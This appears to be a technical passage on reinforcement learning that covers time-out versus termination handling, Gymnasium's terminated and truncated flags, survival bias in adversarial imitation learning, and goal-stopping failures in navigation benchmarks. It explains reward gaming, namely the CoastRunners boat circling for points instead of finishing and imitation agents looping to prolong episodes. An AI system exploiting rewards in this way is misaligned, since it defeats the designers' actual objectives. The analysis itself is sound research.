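This notation handles terminations well but time-outs less easily. A discount of zero at the time-out would make it a termination, and a discount of 0.99 on the jump back to the start would credit the agent with the value of the starting state. Pardo and colleagues avoid both problems by keeping the discount constant and never training the agent on the transition from the last state of one episode to the first state of the next.

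Variable discounts are still used for other purposes. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) multiply the discount by a continuation probability that falls when a robot violates a limit, such as one on joint torque. For ordinary episode endings, they bootstrap at time limits but not at true terminal states, and call this standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored data.

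### From one flag to two

For years the most common software made the mistake easy. Gym, the library that Gymnasium succeeded, returned a single flag called "done" at each step, which meant only that the environment needed a reset. The reason was available in a separate dictionary of extra information, and many programs never read it. They computed

target = r + γ(1 − done)v(s′)

which removes the future at every ending. The Farama Foundation checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 and found that only one, from TensorFlow Agents, handled time-outs correctly.

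Gym 0.26 replaced the flag with two, "terminated" and "truncated", and Gymnasium has kept them. The correct line is now

target = r + γ(1 − terminated)v(s′)

The Farama Foundation considered less disruptive changes, such as a "done" flag with the reason stored inside it, but rejected them because old programs would have kept running without an error and nobody would have noticed they were wrong. TensorFlow Agents has environments output White-style discounts, but the Foundation rejected that too, because Gym was supposed to describe environments without assuming anything about the learning method.

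The "terminated" and "truncated" flags can both be true at once. In the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.common*, the time-limit wrapper sets "truncated" when the step count reaches the limit and leaves "terminated" unchanged, so a robot that falls on that step triggers both. The Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* tests for termination first, which gives the correct target, r. Testing for truncation first would wrongly include future rewards in the target after the robot had fallen.

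### Bootstrapping from the wrong episode

A program can read both flags correctly and still use the wrong state. Training usually runs many copies of an environment side by side, and each copy resets automatically when its episode ends. Towers (2025), in *Deep Dive*, describes three arrangements in Gymnasium:

- In same-step mode, the reset happens within the call that ended the episode. The returned observation is the first one of the new episode, and the true last one sits in a separate field named "final_obs".
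- In next-step mode, the call returns the true last observation. The following call performs the reset and ignores the agent's action.
- In disabled mode, the training program resets finished copies itself.

In same-step mode, a program that bootstraps from the returned observation uses the value of the next episode's first state instead of the state where time ran out. If a robot runs out of time halfway up a staircase, for example, its last step is valued as if it had led back to the bottom. The mistake has no effect at terminations, where the next value is multiplied by zero, and little effect on tasks such as pole-balancing, where a good policy's last state is worth about as much as its first. A quick test on a simple task may therefore miss it.

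In next-step mode, the memory contains a false move from the last observation of one episode to the first of the next, and the program has to leave this move out of training. pseudo-rnd-thoughts' *The Value of Autoresetting* explains how to do this for generalised advantage estimation, but its sample code appears to invert the test for the first step of each batch, so it would keep that step when it should drop it and vice versa.

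Gymnasium's parallel environments used same-step resets until version 1.0, which made next-step resets the default. Version 1.1 supported all three modes after users asked for the old behaviour. Towers warns that one mode can't be converted into another, so training code has to be written for a particular one.

The robot simulator ManiSkill hard-codes same-step mode, as shown in *Source code for mani_skill.vector.wrappers.gymnasium*. PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library restores the true last observation to its proper place, but for Gym versions before 0.22, which discarded that observation, it can only substitute NaN ("not a number"). The GPU routines in *rl-triton* take the continuation value at a time-out as a separate input.

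### When the last state has no reliable value

These methods all replace the missing rewards with an estimate, which may be poor. Suppose V is wrong by 20 at the state where time ran out, and the discount factor is 0.99. An algorithm that sums rewards up to the limit passes on an error of 19.8 to the last step, but only about 1 to a step 300 earlier. In generalised advantage estimation with λ = 1, errors in V cause no bias when the rewards run to a true end, but they do when a time-out cuts the episode short.

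The worst case is a state that the agent reaches only at the time limit. Suppose every episode in a long corridor starts in cell 1 and lasts five steps. The agent can reach cell 6 only on its fifth move, so it never acts there, and the table's row for cell 6 keeps its initial values, as the goal's row did in the four-cell corridor. If those values are zero and γ is 0.9, the target for moving right from cell 5 is 0, the same as if the time-out were a termination. If they are 10, the target is 9, and the agent learns to head for cell 6 only because of the initial values.

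Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that this can make training fail. They studied agents that use a fixed dataset to build a model of the environment, then practise in short simulated runs starting from states in the dataset. Whatever the policy, some states can be reached only on the last step of a run. The algorithm uses the estimated values of these states as targets but never corrects them. Since the agent prefers actions that look good, it seeks out the states whose values happen to be too high, and the errors compound.

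When Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the environment's true dynamics, existing methods failed completely on most of the tasks, so an inaccurate model, the usual explanation for failures in this setting, could not account for these. The agent's rewards stayed below 10, but the learned values had grown so large that only rewards of around 100 million could have justified them. In a small test environment, correcting only the values at the edge states restored learning.

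Ordinary time-outs are usually much less dangerous. A hopper with a steady gait passes through similar poses at step 150 and step 300, so the algorithm has many chances to correct the value of the pose in which time runs out. The risk is greater when episodes are short, all start in the same place and lead steadily away from it. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states enough for the agent to explore the whole space. Sims and colleagues make the value estimates deliberately pessimistic where they are unreliable.

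A time-out can also hide a real failure. In *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*, Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026) estimated from recordings how close a robot arm was to finishing its task. Half of the recordings ended in success and half in a time-out, and an arm that timed out might have been about to succeed or permanently stuck. Their method raises the estimate for a timed-out run if the run passes through states like those in successful runs.

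On a cloth-folding task, this method more than doubled the next-best method's score for recognising states from which success was near. But across the tests it was consistently the worst at recognising hopeless runs. In one task, the arm had to fit a square nut onto a peg and could not recover once it dropped the nut. Before the drop, failed runs often looked the same as successful ones, so states in the failed runs could receive values that were too high.

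Designers can also rely less on the estimate by letting episodes run longer. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) extends each episode beyond its nominal limit until the remaining discounted rewards are too small to matter. If no reward exceeds r_max in size, running k extra steps leaves at most r_max γᵏ/(1 − γ) uncounted. In the example with reward 1 and γ = 0.99, bringing this bound below 1 takes 459 extra steps, so each 300-step episode grows to 759. This requires two and a half times as much simulation and loses some of the variety that frequent resets provide.

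Neither method gives the agent experience of states that arise only later. If a walking robot veers slightly to one side on every stride, it may still be far from any wall after 300 steps, or after 759. The value estimate at the time-out then reflects the open floor where the robot trained, and the policy has had no practice at handling a wall.

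## Setting rewards so that ending an episode is neither a prize nor a penalty

Bootstrapping at time-outs does not change how terminations are treated, so the agent still receives a reward of zero on every step in the absorbing state. Whether that zero is neutral depends on the other rewards. Ending the episode deprives the agent of future reward if its rewards are positive, but spares it further penalties if every step is penalized.

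### What zero is worth

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a reward of +0.5 on every step, the discounted rewards of a run that never ends add up to 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. If stepping onto the goal ends the episode and gives a bonus of 10, an agent standing next to the goal gets 10 by finishing and 50 by lingering forever, so the optimal policy never finishes.

At −0.5 per step, the incentive reverses. A walking robot that stays up for 200 steps accumulates a discounted penalty of 0.5 × (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.99), or about 43, while one that falls on its first step gets a penalty of 0.5. Because discounting reduces a bonus on the 200th step to 13.5% of its value, the bonus would have to exceed about 316 for walking to score better than falling.

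Adding a constant c to every reward is harmless in some tasks but not in others. If a task never ends, the constant raises the return of every policy by c/(1 − γ), so their ranking stays the same. If an episode ends after n steps, the return rises by c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which depends on n. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, note that such a shift changes an episodic problem. The ranking stays the same only if the absorbing state gets the same constant. If c is 0.5, for example, the agent then goes on collecting 0.5 per step after the episode ends, so the constant gives it no reason to put off collecting a goal bonus.

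### Survival bias and termination bias

A designer who writes the reward by hand can check its sign. The problem is easier to miss in adversarial imitation learning, where a neural network called the discriminator produces the reward. The agent gets recordings of an expert but no reward from the task. The discriminator learns to estimate D(s, a), the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert and not from the agent, and the agent earns more reward when this estimate is higher. The discriminator and the agent's own network train in alternation. The best-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016.

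Researchers have used several formulas to turn D into a reward:

| Formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive: −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Negative: log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| Neutral: log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three formulas increase with D, so they favour expert-like behaviour on any single step, but they affect episode length differently. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, pointed out that existing methods implicitly gave the absorbing state a reward of zero. The positive formula then gives the agent an incentive to prolong the episode, and the negative one gives it an incentive to end it. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call these effects survival bias and termination bias.

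Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with a chain of three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 to the goal. The agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the agent's, so a perfectly trained discriminator outputs 0.5 for it. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the agent's, so the output is ½/(½ + ¼) = ⅔. The output for the move back is 0 because the expert never makes it.

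The positive formula converts these outputs into rewards of 0.69, 1.10 and 0. The paper gives the first two as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. At γ = 0.99, the return is 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the detour, so the agent does better by making the wrong move even though the discriminator has identified it perfectly.

Jena and colleagues generalise the argument. They assume an ideal discriminator that pays R for the expert's action in any state and nothing for other actions. One step from the goal, finishing pays R. Alternating forever between a wrong move and the expert's correction pays

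0 + γR + 0 + γ³R + … = γR/(1 − γ²)

The return from looping is at least R once γ reaches 0.618, and almost 50R at γ = 0.99. A real discriminator keeps training, and the reward for finishing rises if the agent seldom finishes, so in theory the looping need not last. In the experiments, however, agents with the positive reward kept looping until the time limit and almost never completed a task.

Survival bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every pair, so the agent received 0.69 per step whatever it did and learned nothing about the expert. On the simulated hopper, whose episodes end when it falls, this agent still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score. That beat behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's recorded actions. A good score on the hopper is therefore weak evidence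 that an imitation method has learned a good reward.

### A learned reward for the absorbing state

The remedy in Discriminator-Actor-Critic is to let the discriminator rate the absorbing state as well. If the agent takes its last action a_T in state s_T, the return from that step is

R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γr(sₐ, ·) + γ²r(sₐ, ·) + … = r(s_T, a_T) + γr(sₐ, ·)/(1 − γ)

Here sₐ is the absorbing state, and the dot stands for any action. The program adds a step from sₐ to itself at the end of every terminated episode, both the expert's and the agent's. An extra input to the networks indicates whether a state is absorbing. If the expert's episodes usually end and the agent's do not, the discriminator learns to rate the absorbing state highly, and ending becomes attractive. If the expert never ends an episode by falling, the discriminator learns to give the absorbing state a low rating, and ending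 becomes unattractive.

If the absorbing state in the three-state chain gets a reward of 0.69 per step, the expert's route is worth 69.7 and the detour 69.0, so the detour is no longer the better choice. Kostrikov and colleagues found that calculating the absorbing state's total discounted reward with the closed formula was much less stable in practice than bootstrapping from the state's estimated value.

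They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach one of three blocks as quickly as possible, or push one block against another. People had recorded 600 demonstrations in virtual reality. The agent failed completely with the positive reward and no treatment of the absorbing state, but it soon imitated the demonstrations with the learned reward.

### Several endings and one absorbing state

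Jena and colleagues object that Discriminator-Actor-Critic uses the same absorbing state for every ending, good or bad. At γ = 0.99, that state's reward has 99 times as much total weight in the return as the last action's reward. An agent that ends the episode the wrong way can therefore collect nearly as much reward as one that completes the task.

The proposed alternative is the neutral formula, which an earlier method called AIRL had already used. If a wrong move gives a reward of −R instead of zero, alternating between wrong and right moves yields −R + γR − γ²R + … = −R/(1 + γ). This total is negative, so the agent should finish the episode.

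They compared the formulas in five small gridworlds. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends an episode early. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends it, but only the red door counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, opening the blue door ends it, and the agent must have opened the red one first. In DistShift, both the goal and a strip of lava end it. The success rates were:

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
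| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Discriminator-Actor-Critic | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Neutral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The 0.26 in GoToDoor is about what an agent would score by opening doors at random, which fits the objection. But Jena and colleagues wrote their own version of Discriminator-Actor-Critic that learns only from fresh experience, whereas the original uses a replay buffer. The neutral formula's lead over the negative one is also small in places. Each figure comes from 60 runs, so 0.97 against 0.93 is a difference of two or three runs.

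The argument for neutral rewards also has a gap, because it assumes that the agent can make only one right move after each wrong one. Suppose a wrong move next to the goal sends the agent back nine steps. The agent can then earn R nine times on the way back before making the wrong move again. With the ideal discriminator and γ = 0.99, repeating this loop forever is worth about 79R, while finishing is worth R. A real discriminator would lower these rewards as the agent repeated the moves, but the formula itself doesn't rule out the loop.

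Neutral rewards did much worse on tasks where the agent mainly has to stay upright. In *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, Wang (2021) tried eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks, scaling the scores so that an expert gets about 1. With PPO, the positive formula scored above 0.9 on all six tasks, while the neutral one scored roughly zero on the ant, the hopper and a two-legged walker. Kostrikov and colleagues had already described a likely cause. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so most neutral rewards are negative and the agent learns to end its episodes quickly.

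The negative formula failed on the same three robots. It worked on the half-cheetah and on a reaching arm, where the agent cannot end an episode early. Wang concludes that survival bias may be less widespread than people think. But most of these tasks reward survival, so the bias would help in them. The learning algorithm also mattered. On another walking task, the neutral formula did poorly with PPO and very well with TD3.

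### Later remedies

If the rewards are fixed in advance, the program can calculate the absorbing state's value instead of learning it. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) in effect gives one constant reward for the expert's moves and a lower one for the agent's. An absorbing state with reward r then has value r/(1 − γ).

In one experiment with a simulated humanoid, researchers set the agent's reward to −2, which makes a fall worth −200. With this treatment, the agent learned the task. Without it, moves that led to a fall had an average value between −2 and −6, and some runs failed. In those runs, ordinary moves had average values about as low or lower, so the agent had little reason to avoid falling.

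A simpler fix is enough if success is the only thing that ends an episode early. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a large pretrained robot policy on six simulated manipulation tasks and treats success as an absorbing state. It subtracts the highest reward found in the demonstrations from every learned reward and clips the result to keep it negative, so the agent can't gain by hovering just short of success. On a precise insertion task, the success rate rose from 14% to 92%, although the experiments do not isolate the effect of the negative rewards. In a task with lava, where failure also ends the episode, negative rewards would bring back termination bias.

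The bias can arise even without explicit rewards. In contrastive reinforcement learning, the agent learns which states tend to lead to which goals by comparing the futures it has observed. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) shows that this method overestimates the value of risky states when episodes end at failure. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that falls after 10 steps has about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of the discounted future of one that never falls. The method compares only the relative frequencies of future states, so it does not account for the missing 90%. The paper corrects for this in two places, the value estimates and the policy's objective, but leaves a proper treatment of time-outs to future work.

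### Circling instead of finishing

A hand-written reward can also let an agent gain by postponing the end of an episode. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% more than human players on average without having to finish the race.

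Suppose a loop pays r every k steps, starting now, and finishing now would pay R and end the episode. The loop is worth

r + γᵏr + γ²ᵏr + … = r/(1 − γᵏ)

The agent therefore prefers to loop if r/(1 − γᵏ) > R. For r = 1, k = 20 and γ = 0.99, the left side is about 5.5, so a finishing bonus of 5 is too small. If the finish line is 100 steps away and there are no targets on the way, the bonus has to exceed 15.

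A more far-sighted agent has more reason to loop. The loop is worth only about 1.1 at γ = 0.9 but about 50 at γ = 0.999, and its value grows without bound as γ approaches 1. Handling time-outs correctly adds to the effect. With γ = 0.999 and 300-step episodes, the loop is worth about 13 before the time limit, and bootstrapping raises that to the full 50. The agent is then estimating the return correctly, and the problem is the reward. Left running, such a boat would probably keep circling, but the circle would be an attractor only if the boat returned to it after a disturbance.

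DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward meant to guide the agent towards the real objective, and notes that such rewards can change the optimal policy unless they are potential-based. Ng, Harada and Russell had analysed this kind of shaping in 1999. The designer gives each state a number ψ(s), its potential, and pays γψ(s′) − ψ(s) for a move from s to s′. Over n steps the intermediate terms cancel, leaving

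γⁿψ(sₙ) − ψ(s₀)

If the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to zero and the shaping total is −ψ(s₀) whatever the agent does, so circling earns nothing extra. If the episode ends after n steps, that term is zero only when the terminal state has a potential of zero. A designer who gives the goal a potential of 10 because it is the best place to be therefore adds a prize for ending there, and giving a fall a potential of −10 adds a penalty for falling.

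### Counting the rewards after a reset

A designer can also treat the task as continuing, so that the end of an episode doesn't need a value. A reset is then an ordinary step with a negative reward, and the rewards after it still count. Wan and colleagues studied such tasks with predefined resets, with resets chosen by the agent, and with none. Their main experiments used simulated robots and tested PPO and three algorithms that learn from stored experience (DDPG, TD3 and SAC). They measured the average reward per step.

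With predefined resets, the robot returned to its starting pose whenever it fell or flipped over, and received a penalty of 10. Agents trained on this continuing version usually got more reward per step than agents trained on the episodic version, and fell more often. For example, two humanoid agents trained with SAC were each run for 10,000 steps in the continuing version. The one trained on that version averaged a reward of 8.01 per step with about 164 resets, while the one trained on the episodic version averaged 6.16 with 1.4 resets.

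The rewards account for the difference. The continuing agent receives 8 per step, so a fall sets it back by a little over one step's reward, plus whatever it loses while getting up to speed. For the episodic agent, a fall cancels all later rewards, which are worth about 600 at 6.16 per step and γ = 0.99. Zero reward in the absorbing state is therefore a severe penalty for this robot, though the designer never chose its size.

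Wan and colleagues then changed the reset cost from 1 to 100. The humanoid results were as follows, with the cost left out of the reward and the resets counted over 10,000 steps:

| Algorithm | Reward per step, cost 1 | Reward per step, cost 100 | Resets, cost 1 | Resets, cost 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDPG | 7.76 | 7.47 | 338 | 76 |
| TD3 | 6.21 | 7.78 | 275 | 5.5 |
| SAC | 7.64 | 7.61 | 215 | 2.2 |
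| PPO | 7.66 | 6.28 | 202 | 112 |

With SAC, the higher reset cost removed 99% of the falls and hardly changed the reward. With TD3, it reduced falls and raised the reward, so the agent had not found the best policy at the lower cost. But on the ant, the higher cost lowered DDPG's reward from 7.13 to 4.60. Wan and colleagues conclude that the reset cost is partly a tuning parameter for the algorithm, and that nobody yet knows how to choose it.

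In one set of experiments, the agent had an extra action that set the probability of a reset on each step, so it could decide when to reset. This sometimes helped, for example with PPO on the half-cheetah and the ant. On the humanoid, all four algorithms did considerably worse than with predefined resets. DDPG's final policy reset on almost a third of its steps and earned a reward of 4.10 per step, less than the roughly 4.6 that random actions earned with predefined resets.

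Without resets, no algorithm learned a reasonable policy in most runs on three of the five tasks. Adding random resets, at most one per 100 steps on average, improved many of the results, and Wan and colleagues identified two reasons. A humanoid that was supposed to stand up got stuck in a small set of poor positions, and a reset would have freed it. One of a swimming robot's angles had no limit and drifted to about −50 radians during the first million steps, so the network kept receiving inputs it had never seen. When the researchers wrapped the angles into a single turn, which leaves the physics unchanged, the swimmer improved greatly with three of the four algorithms.

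Adding a constant to every reward should also be harmless when a task is treated as continuing. In practice, adding 100 raises all values by 10,000 at γ = 0.99, and a network then has trouble representing the small differences between states. On the humanoid with predefined resets, three of the four algorithms then performed worse than random actions. Reward centering, which subtracts a running estimate of the average reward, kept the drop in performance below 8%.

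Outside simulation, a person usually has to reset the robot. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a second policy to bring the robot back to its starting state. This second policy took over whenever its value estimate suggested that the main policy's next action would make getting back too unlikely. This halved the number of manual resets on a simulated pushing task and cut them by a factor of ten on a task where a robot ran near a cliff.

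They also trained a single policy with no resets to catch a ball in a cup. Once the ball was in the cup, the agent earned the maximum reward by keeping it there, so it got little practice at catching. When they started it with the ball hanging below the cup, it failed.

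## Getting an agent to stop at its goal or stay there

If the environment ends every episode at the first success, the agent never has to learn to stop. A robot that rolls across its target at full speed gets the same score as one that parks on it. The difference shows only when episodes continue past the first success or the agent has to end them itself.

### Four failures that an automatic ending hides

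An agent passes its goal when it enters the goal area and keeps moving as if it had not arrived. It may have failed to detect the goal or arrived too fast to stop. In a log, the distance to the goal drops below the success radius for a few steps and then rises again, with no change in the actions.

An agent can also settle at the goal and leave later, which appears in the log as a long stretch inside the goal area followed by an exit. Something in the policy's input, such as a clock or a memory, may have kept changing after arrival, or the objective may reward going elsewhere. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) gives an example of the second cause. The agent plans with a learned model, and its objective combines a preference for the goal with a bonus for gaining information. At the standard setting, it learned to hold a pendulum upright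 and to balance a pole on a cart with all six random seeds. With ten times the bonus, it succeeded with four seeds on the pendulum and two on the cart, because some agents kept exploring instead of holding the goal.

Some agents undo their result, for example by reopening a drawer they have just closed. If a command flips a switch, an agent that hasn't registered its success may repeat the command and flip the switch back. The agent's position may not change, so the log has to record at every step whether the goal condition holds. When a result is undone, the condition becomes true and later false.

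Dithering means switching between small opposing actions near the goal without settling. Coarse actions can cause it. If a robot moves 0.25 m at a time and its target is 0.1 m ahead, one step takes it 0.15 m past the target. It then turns round and steps back to where it started, and the target is behind it again. In the log, the actions alternate, the distance to the target stays within a narrow band, and the path keeps getting longer.

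A policy that can choose any step size has a related problem. Let e be the distance to the target. Suppose the policy corrects a fraction K of it on every step, while a constant load, such as gravity on a slope, pushes the system back by g. Then

eₜ₊₁ = (1 − K)eₜ + g

The system comes to rest short of the target by e = g/K, which control engineers call the steady-state error. With g = 0.1 m, raising K from 0.5 to 1.9 shrinks the error from 0.2 m to about 0.05 m. But 1 − K is then −0.9, so the system jumps from one side of its resting point to the other and settles slowly. At K = 2 it never settles. A trained network can learn to compensate for a load it met in training, but the error returns under an unfamiliar load.

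An automatic ending also hides premature stops, since an agent that can't end the episode can't end it too soon.

### Success and oracle success

Navigation provides the best measurements of these failures, because its benchmarks require the agent to issue a STOP action. In object-goal navigation, the agent searches an unfamiliar building for a kind of object, such as a towel. In vision-and-language navigation, it follows a written description of a route. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent stops close enough to the goal. The oracle success rate is the share in which it enters the goal area at any time. The difference between the two rates is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal area but fails to stop there. This difference would be zero if episodes ended automatically when the agent first arrived.

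Four studies allow this comparison. *STOPWATCH* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a pretrained vision-language model to search for objects. *AlphaNav* (Karim, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a small one to follow routes. The other two tested OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6-Astra on route-following without any navigation training. *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (Dai, Wu and Zhu, 2026) placed it in a workflow that chose what it saw and checked its actions. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave it little more than a camera and the movement commands.

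| System | Goal radius | Ever entered | Succeeded | Entered but failed | Never entered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End-to-end object search | 0.25 m | 76% | 52% | 24% | 24% |
| AlphaNav | 3 m | 62.2% | 53.3% | 8.9% | 37.8% |
| GPT-6-Astra, managed workflow | 3 m | 62% | 52% | 10% | 38% |
| GPT-6-Astra, minimal interface | 3 m | 83.7% | 81.3% | 2.3% | 16.3% |

The tasks and test sets differ, so the table can't be used to rank the systems. The goal radius alone could explain much of the difference in the "entered but failed" column. A robot that walks straight through the middle of the goal area in 0.25 m steps has about two steps in which to stop if the radius is 0.25 m, and about 24 if it is 3 m.

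### Walking past the object

One system that Liu and colleagues tested had to find a flower vase. It came within 0.25 m of the vase at step 40, with the vase in view, but then turned away and stopped 7.4 m from it at step 280.

They trace such failures to how these policies learn. The policy copies an expert that explores in the same way whatever object it is looking for, so nearly every recorded step is an example of searching, and the skill carries over to new objects. Stopping, which depends on recognising the particular object, appears only once per demonstration, at the end, and only for the categories used in training. Their 3.1 million demonstrations contain 250 million frames, or about 80 for each STOP.

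To test what the policy lacked, the researchers gave it a short text before every action. The text, taken from the simulator's annotations, listed the kinds of objects in view and the distance to the goal. Success rose from 52% to 89%.

Only about half of that gain, 19 of the 37 points, came from goals the policy had been walking past, as failures after arrival fell from 24% of episodes to 5%. The other 18 points came from episodes in which the policy had never got within 0.25 m of the goal. Many of these had probably ended with a stop in the wrong place, since wrong stops disappeared and left time-outs as the only failures. The experiment is good evidence that the policy could not detect when it had arrived, but weaker evidence that the scarcity of STOP examples was the reason, because Liu and colleagues did not vary the number of examples.

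Some apparent stopping errors are scoring errors. Under the benchmark's official rule, an agent looking for a couch fails if it stops at one labelled "sofa". When Liu and colleagues merged such labels and removed the episodes with wrong annotations, the expert's measured success rate on the benchmark's unseen object categories rose from 72% to 96%.

### Stopping too soon

Karim and colleagues found mostly the opposite error, stopping too far from the goal. Over three training seeds, AlphaNav ended 34.0% of episodes with a stop without ever having made a decision within 3 m of the goal. It stopped more than 5 m away in 32.4% of episodes, which accounted for 69.3% of its failures.

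They then left the navigation unchanged but replaced the learned stop with an oracle that ended the run within 1.5 m of the goal. For one trained model, success rose from 53.6% to 72.5%. That is higher than the model's oracle success rate of 62.2% because that rate counts only the places an agent visited before its own stop, while the oracle stop also let the agent continue on runs it would have ended too soon. At least 10 of the 19 points gained must come from those runs. When agents stop too early, the oracle success rate therefore understates what perfect stopping would achieve.

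Scarce examples can't be the whole explanation. AlphaNav's training gives every decision a stop label, positive if the agent is within 2 m of the goal, and gives the rarer positive labels extra weight. The stop signal is fairly good, ranking a decision near the goal above one farther away 89% of the time, but a single false alarm ends the episode. If an agent makes 20 decisions on the way to its goal and has a 2% chance of stopping wrongly at each, about a third of its runs end early (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33).

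The agent stops when its estimated probability of being near the goal exceeds 0.9, and adjusting this threshold didn't help. When the agent stopped, the estimate averaged 0.955, but it was within 2 m of the goal only 45.4% of the time. Every lower threshold reduced success, and even choosing the best threshold for each episode after the fact would have given a success rate of only 61.5%. Karim and colleagues also trained a version with half the calibration error, so its probabilities matched the actual frequencies more closely, but it stopped far from the goal just as often.

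An agent can stop in the wrong place because it sees a plausible landmark. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Uni-LaViRA* that, on instructions of about 120 words, their earlier system often lost track of completed steps and stopped at the first matching landmark. A better stop rule doesn't correct route errors. When Karim and colleagues replaced the route predictions with perfect ones but kept the learned stop, success rose to 84.6%, higher than with a perfect stop alone. Replacing both raised it to 99.7%.

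### One model with two interfaces

In the managed workflow, GPT-6-Astra rarely stopped in the wrong place. Dai and colleagues ran 50 episodes of up to 100 actions each. The workflow accepted a stop in 21 of them, and 18 of those stops were correct. The other three were 3.04, 3.37 and 4.07 m from the goal, outside the 3 m radius.

The other 29 episodes ran out of actions, eight of them with the agent inside the goal area. One ended 0.68 m from the goal while the model was still issuing forward commands. The reported 52% success rate counts these eight as successes. If success requires an accepted stop, as in the study of the minimal interface, the rate is 36%.

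Dai and colleagues tested the model with the minimal interface and a budget of 500 actions. At its highest reasoning setting, it issued STOP in 96 to 99 of 100 episodes. In each of three runs, the model never entered the goal area in 15 to 18 of the failed episodes and entered it in one to three, so most of the remaining errors were in the route it took. In one failure, it entered the goal area but ended 12.3 m from the goal, reporting a fire extinguisher beside a doorway.

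One episode in both studies, a route from a closet through a bedroom to a bathroom, shows how much the surrounding software can matter. In the managed workflow, the model correctly reported that it had finished a turn and still had to go through the doorway, but the agent kept rotating on the spot. The control software had blocked forward movement, once because an earlier attempt in that direction had failed and once because an obstacle seemed too close. With the minimal interface, the model walked through and stopped 0.1 m from the goal. The action budget and the reasoning setting also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Still, a log of an agent turning back and forth isn't enough to show that the policy is at fault.

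### Undone results and repeated actions

Navigation goals don't move, so these benchmarks can't show an agent undoing its work. *SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten vision-language models on 870 simulated household tasks, such as turning off running taps. A rule-based program carried out the models' commands, and the models saw only images of the results. A model succeeded only if it stopped and the final state met every goal condition.

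If each episode had ended when the goal conditions first held, success would have risen by 9.0 to 11.7 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-6-Astra, the strongest model, would have succeeded in about 54% of episodes instead of 42.1%. Some agents may have reversed a finished result, while others may have left it intact but used up their calls without stopping. Checking whether the goal conditions still held at the last step would distinguish the two cases.

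Wei and colleagues also found that in about a third of failed episodes, the model issued the same command at least three times in a row. This is closer to stalling than to dithering, which involves opposing actions. Telling the models whether their last action had worked only reduced that share to 22–26%. For one model, a rule against the third identical call cut the share of episodes with repeats by 17.6 percentage points, but its success rate on one of the benchmark's two sets of tasks rose only from 21.6% to 23.4%. This suggests that repetition was mostly a symptom of some other difficulty.

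AlphaNav's controller has a similar guard, which adds two forward moves after a run of decisions that only turned the robot. The guard accounted for 5.2% of all decisions. None of these figures measures how far from its target a trained controller stops, or how much it jitters there.

### The mountain car without its ending

In the mountain car problem, an underpowered car starts in a valley and has to rock back and forth until it is fast enough to climb the hill on the right. Gym ends the episode when the car reaches position 0.45. Nuijten and de Vries removed this ending, ran each episode for 400 steps and measured the share of steps the car spent at or beyond 0.45.

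The agent spent 66% of its second episode there but only 38% of its tenth. A policy that chose full throttle forwards or backwards at random every ten steps spent 32% of its time there.

The shape of the track explains why the random policy, which reached the goal region in 72% of its episodes, did so well. The ground slopes down from the hilltop, at about 0.52, to the end of the track at 0.6, so a car that gets over the hilltop rolls to the end and stays there unless it drives back. Gym makes it harder to drive back because it stops the car's position at the end of the track without setting its velocity to zero, so the velocity can keep rising while the car stands still. With Gym's constants, a car at the maximum velocity has to reverse at full power for about 75 steps before it moves.

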